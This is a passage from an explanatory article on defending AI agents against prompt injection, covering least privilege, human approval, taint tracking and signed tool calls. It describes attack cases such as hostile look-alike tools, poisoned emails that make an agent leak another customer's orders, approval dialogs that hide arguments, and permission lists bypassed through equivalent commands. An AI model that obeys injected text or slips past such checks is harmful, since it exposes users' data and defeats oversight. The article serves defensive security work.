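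Developers can fix this leak by removing outside text from error messages, but a real system has many such routes, including logs. Ji and colleagues argue that only a mathematical proof of non-interference across every route would justify calling an agent provably secure. They concede that complete isolation is often impractical. Coding agents, for instance, have to read errors to correct their work.

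The guarantees also depend on which inputs are assumed to be trustworthy. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages and the tool descriptions as trusted, so their guarantee doesn't cover poisoned tool descriptions. Ji and colleagues found a related weakness on Agent Security Bench, where attackers supply tools that resemble legitimate ones and a planner can select a hostile tool before reading any data. Attacks there succeeded 7.2% of the time against CaMeL, compared with 31.0% against undefended GPT-4o.

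### Least privilege

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that gives each program only the access its task requires. It makes P(r) smaller because the agent can't perform an action if it lacks the tool or permission for it, but the agent can still be hijacked. The support agent needs to read one customer's orders at a time and reply to the person who wrote, so it doesn't need a general database query, a tool that emails any address, or a password that also works for the payment system.

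Fendley and colleagues recommend applying the rule along the whole path of an attack. Developers should either let only authorised people start a privileged agent or have a maintainer approve outside input first. The agent's process should hold no long-lived secrets it doesn't need. Developers should also restrict where the agent can write, since an attacker can't use a stolen password without a way to receive it.

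Partial restrictions are less reliable. Fendley and colleagues found that a list of permitted commands could include one that looked harmless but had the same effect as a forbidden command. Some workflows removed secrets from the commands that an agent ran but left them in the agent's own process, and some sandboxes protected files but left the network open. A tool that does one thing is usually easier to secure than a general tool with a list of exceptions.

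### Human approval

A person can approve actions when a policy can't decide whether to allow them. LangGraph and n8n can both pause for an employee's answer, though few n8n templates do. The shop's workflow could reasonably pause before issuing a refund above a certain amount or changing a delivery address.

The workflow has to block the action until the employee approves it. joe-b-security's generated workflows created approval records but acted without waiting for the answer. The employee also has to see the exact tool call with all its arguments, not the model's description of it. In Invariant Labs' attack, Cursor's approval dialog left out some arguments. After the employee approves a call, the code should run that same call instead of having the model generate it again.

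If an employee spent 30 seconds approving each reply to 10,000 emails a month, the work would take about 83 hours. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would respond to constant requests by clicking "OK" as fast as possible, so approval would fail badly as a security measure. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among its limitations, and Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue".

These are security experts' predictions, not measurements of how often agent users approve hostile actions. Willison's supporting example is a single incident in which Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. It shows that experts can be fooled, but not how quickly attention declines as requests increase. The prediction is still plausible enough that the shop should keep approvals rare and use policies for routine cases.

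### Newer work on tracking and authorisation

Labels can be too coarse, because a language model changes text as it processes it. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished run to find out whether untrusted data influenced an important action. It looks for three kinds of influence:

- The data may reappear in other words, for example when an agent paraphrases a web page in a report. NeuroTaint compares meanings as well as exact wording.
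- The data may change which tool the agent uses without appearing in the tool's arguments. NeuroTaint replaces the suspicious text with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have acted the same way.
- The data may enter memory in one session and affect an action days later. NeuroTaint saves a record of the source along with the memory.

A practical way to test non-interference is to replace the text, which changes u, and check whether A changes. The test compares only a few versions of the data, so it cannot show that the guarantee holds for all of them.

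On a benchmark of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint detected 93.5% of the flows from untrusted data to important actions, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. However, Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for, and Microsoft built FIDES to block calls rather than to audit logs. NeuroTaint works after the run, so it can't block anything, but it could help the shop discover a leak that would otherwise look like an ordinary lookup and reply.

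#### Signed tool calls

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) focuses on enforcing policies across several frameworks. Each agent and tool has its own cryptographic key. An agent signs each call, including its arguments and the policy that applies, and the receiving tool checks the signature and the policy before it runs. Nobody without the agent's key can forge a call or change its arguments in transit.

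When several policies apply, the tool allows an action only if every policy allows it, so adding a policy can only reduce what an agent may do. If the shop's general policy forbids access to payment data, no policy for an individual agent can restore it. An agent also can't delegate more authority than it has.

A policy can also require a signed record that an earlier step took place. Rajagopalan and Rao give the example of a policy that allows a data export only after a record proves that the data is anonymous. A publishing tool that required a signed approval could have prevented the mistake in joe-b-security's workflows.

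A signature identifies the agent that made a call but doesn't show why the agent made it. If a hostile email causes the support agent to look up another customer's order, the agent will sign the lookup with its own valid key. Only the policy, which the shop still has to write, can block that lookup.

Rajagopalan and Rao provide adapters for nine frameworks and interfaces, including CrewAI and LangChain, but list neither LangGraph nor n8n. They report that their system blocked every violation in 174 test cases with no false alarms. Independent tests would be more convincing, because the researchers tested their own system and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, a company in this field.

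### Weighing the guarantee against its cost

These designs lose more utility when the task depends more on untrusted data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would be correct whatever the data contained. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is an example, because the agent can pass them along in a variable without reading them. The agent can also have a quarantined model summarise them first.

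An agent asked to complete today's tasks in a to-do list, however, has to read the list before it can decide which tools to use. A policy that keeps untrusted text away from that decision makes the request impossible. The developer can loosen the policy, ask a person, or refuse such requests. AgentDojo probably understates this problem, because few of its tasks require the agent to change its plan.

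Writing policies takes effort too, and language models are not yet a good substitute for people. Ji and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules without changing the agent loop. With handwritten rules, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or Agent Security Bench. When a language model wrote the rules, 2.7% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 6.3% on Agent Security Bench. In one failure, the model's rules restricted which bill the agent could read but not whom it could pay.

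The handwritten rules added almost no time, and the agent completed 72.2% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 80.4% without them. Ji and colleagues point out that these rules contained a lot of prior knowledge about the tasks. A business that has never listed its agent's legitimate actions would have to do so before writing such rules.

Rajagopalan and Rao try to reduce the work by letting policies inherit from each other. They estimate that M users and N resources need about log M + N policies instead of M × N separate rules. For 1,000 users and 50 resources, that is about 53 policies instead of 50,000 rules. But the logarithm is based on the number of levels in an organisation rather than its departments, so a company whose departments all need their own rules would need considerably more policies.

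These drawbacks are minor for the support agent. Its task is narrow, its plan fits in a few lines, and its most important rule is that customers may receive only their own orders. Emails that don't fit the plan can go to an employee, who would have handled them anyway. A general assistant that reads anything and can use dozens of tools has no short list of permitted actions, so its developer would have to give up much of its usefulness or much of the guarantee.
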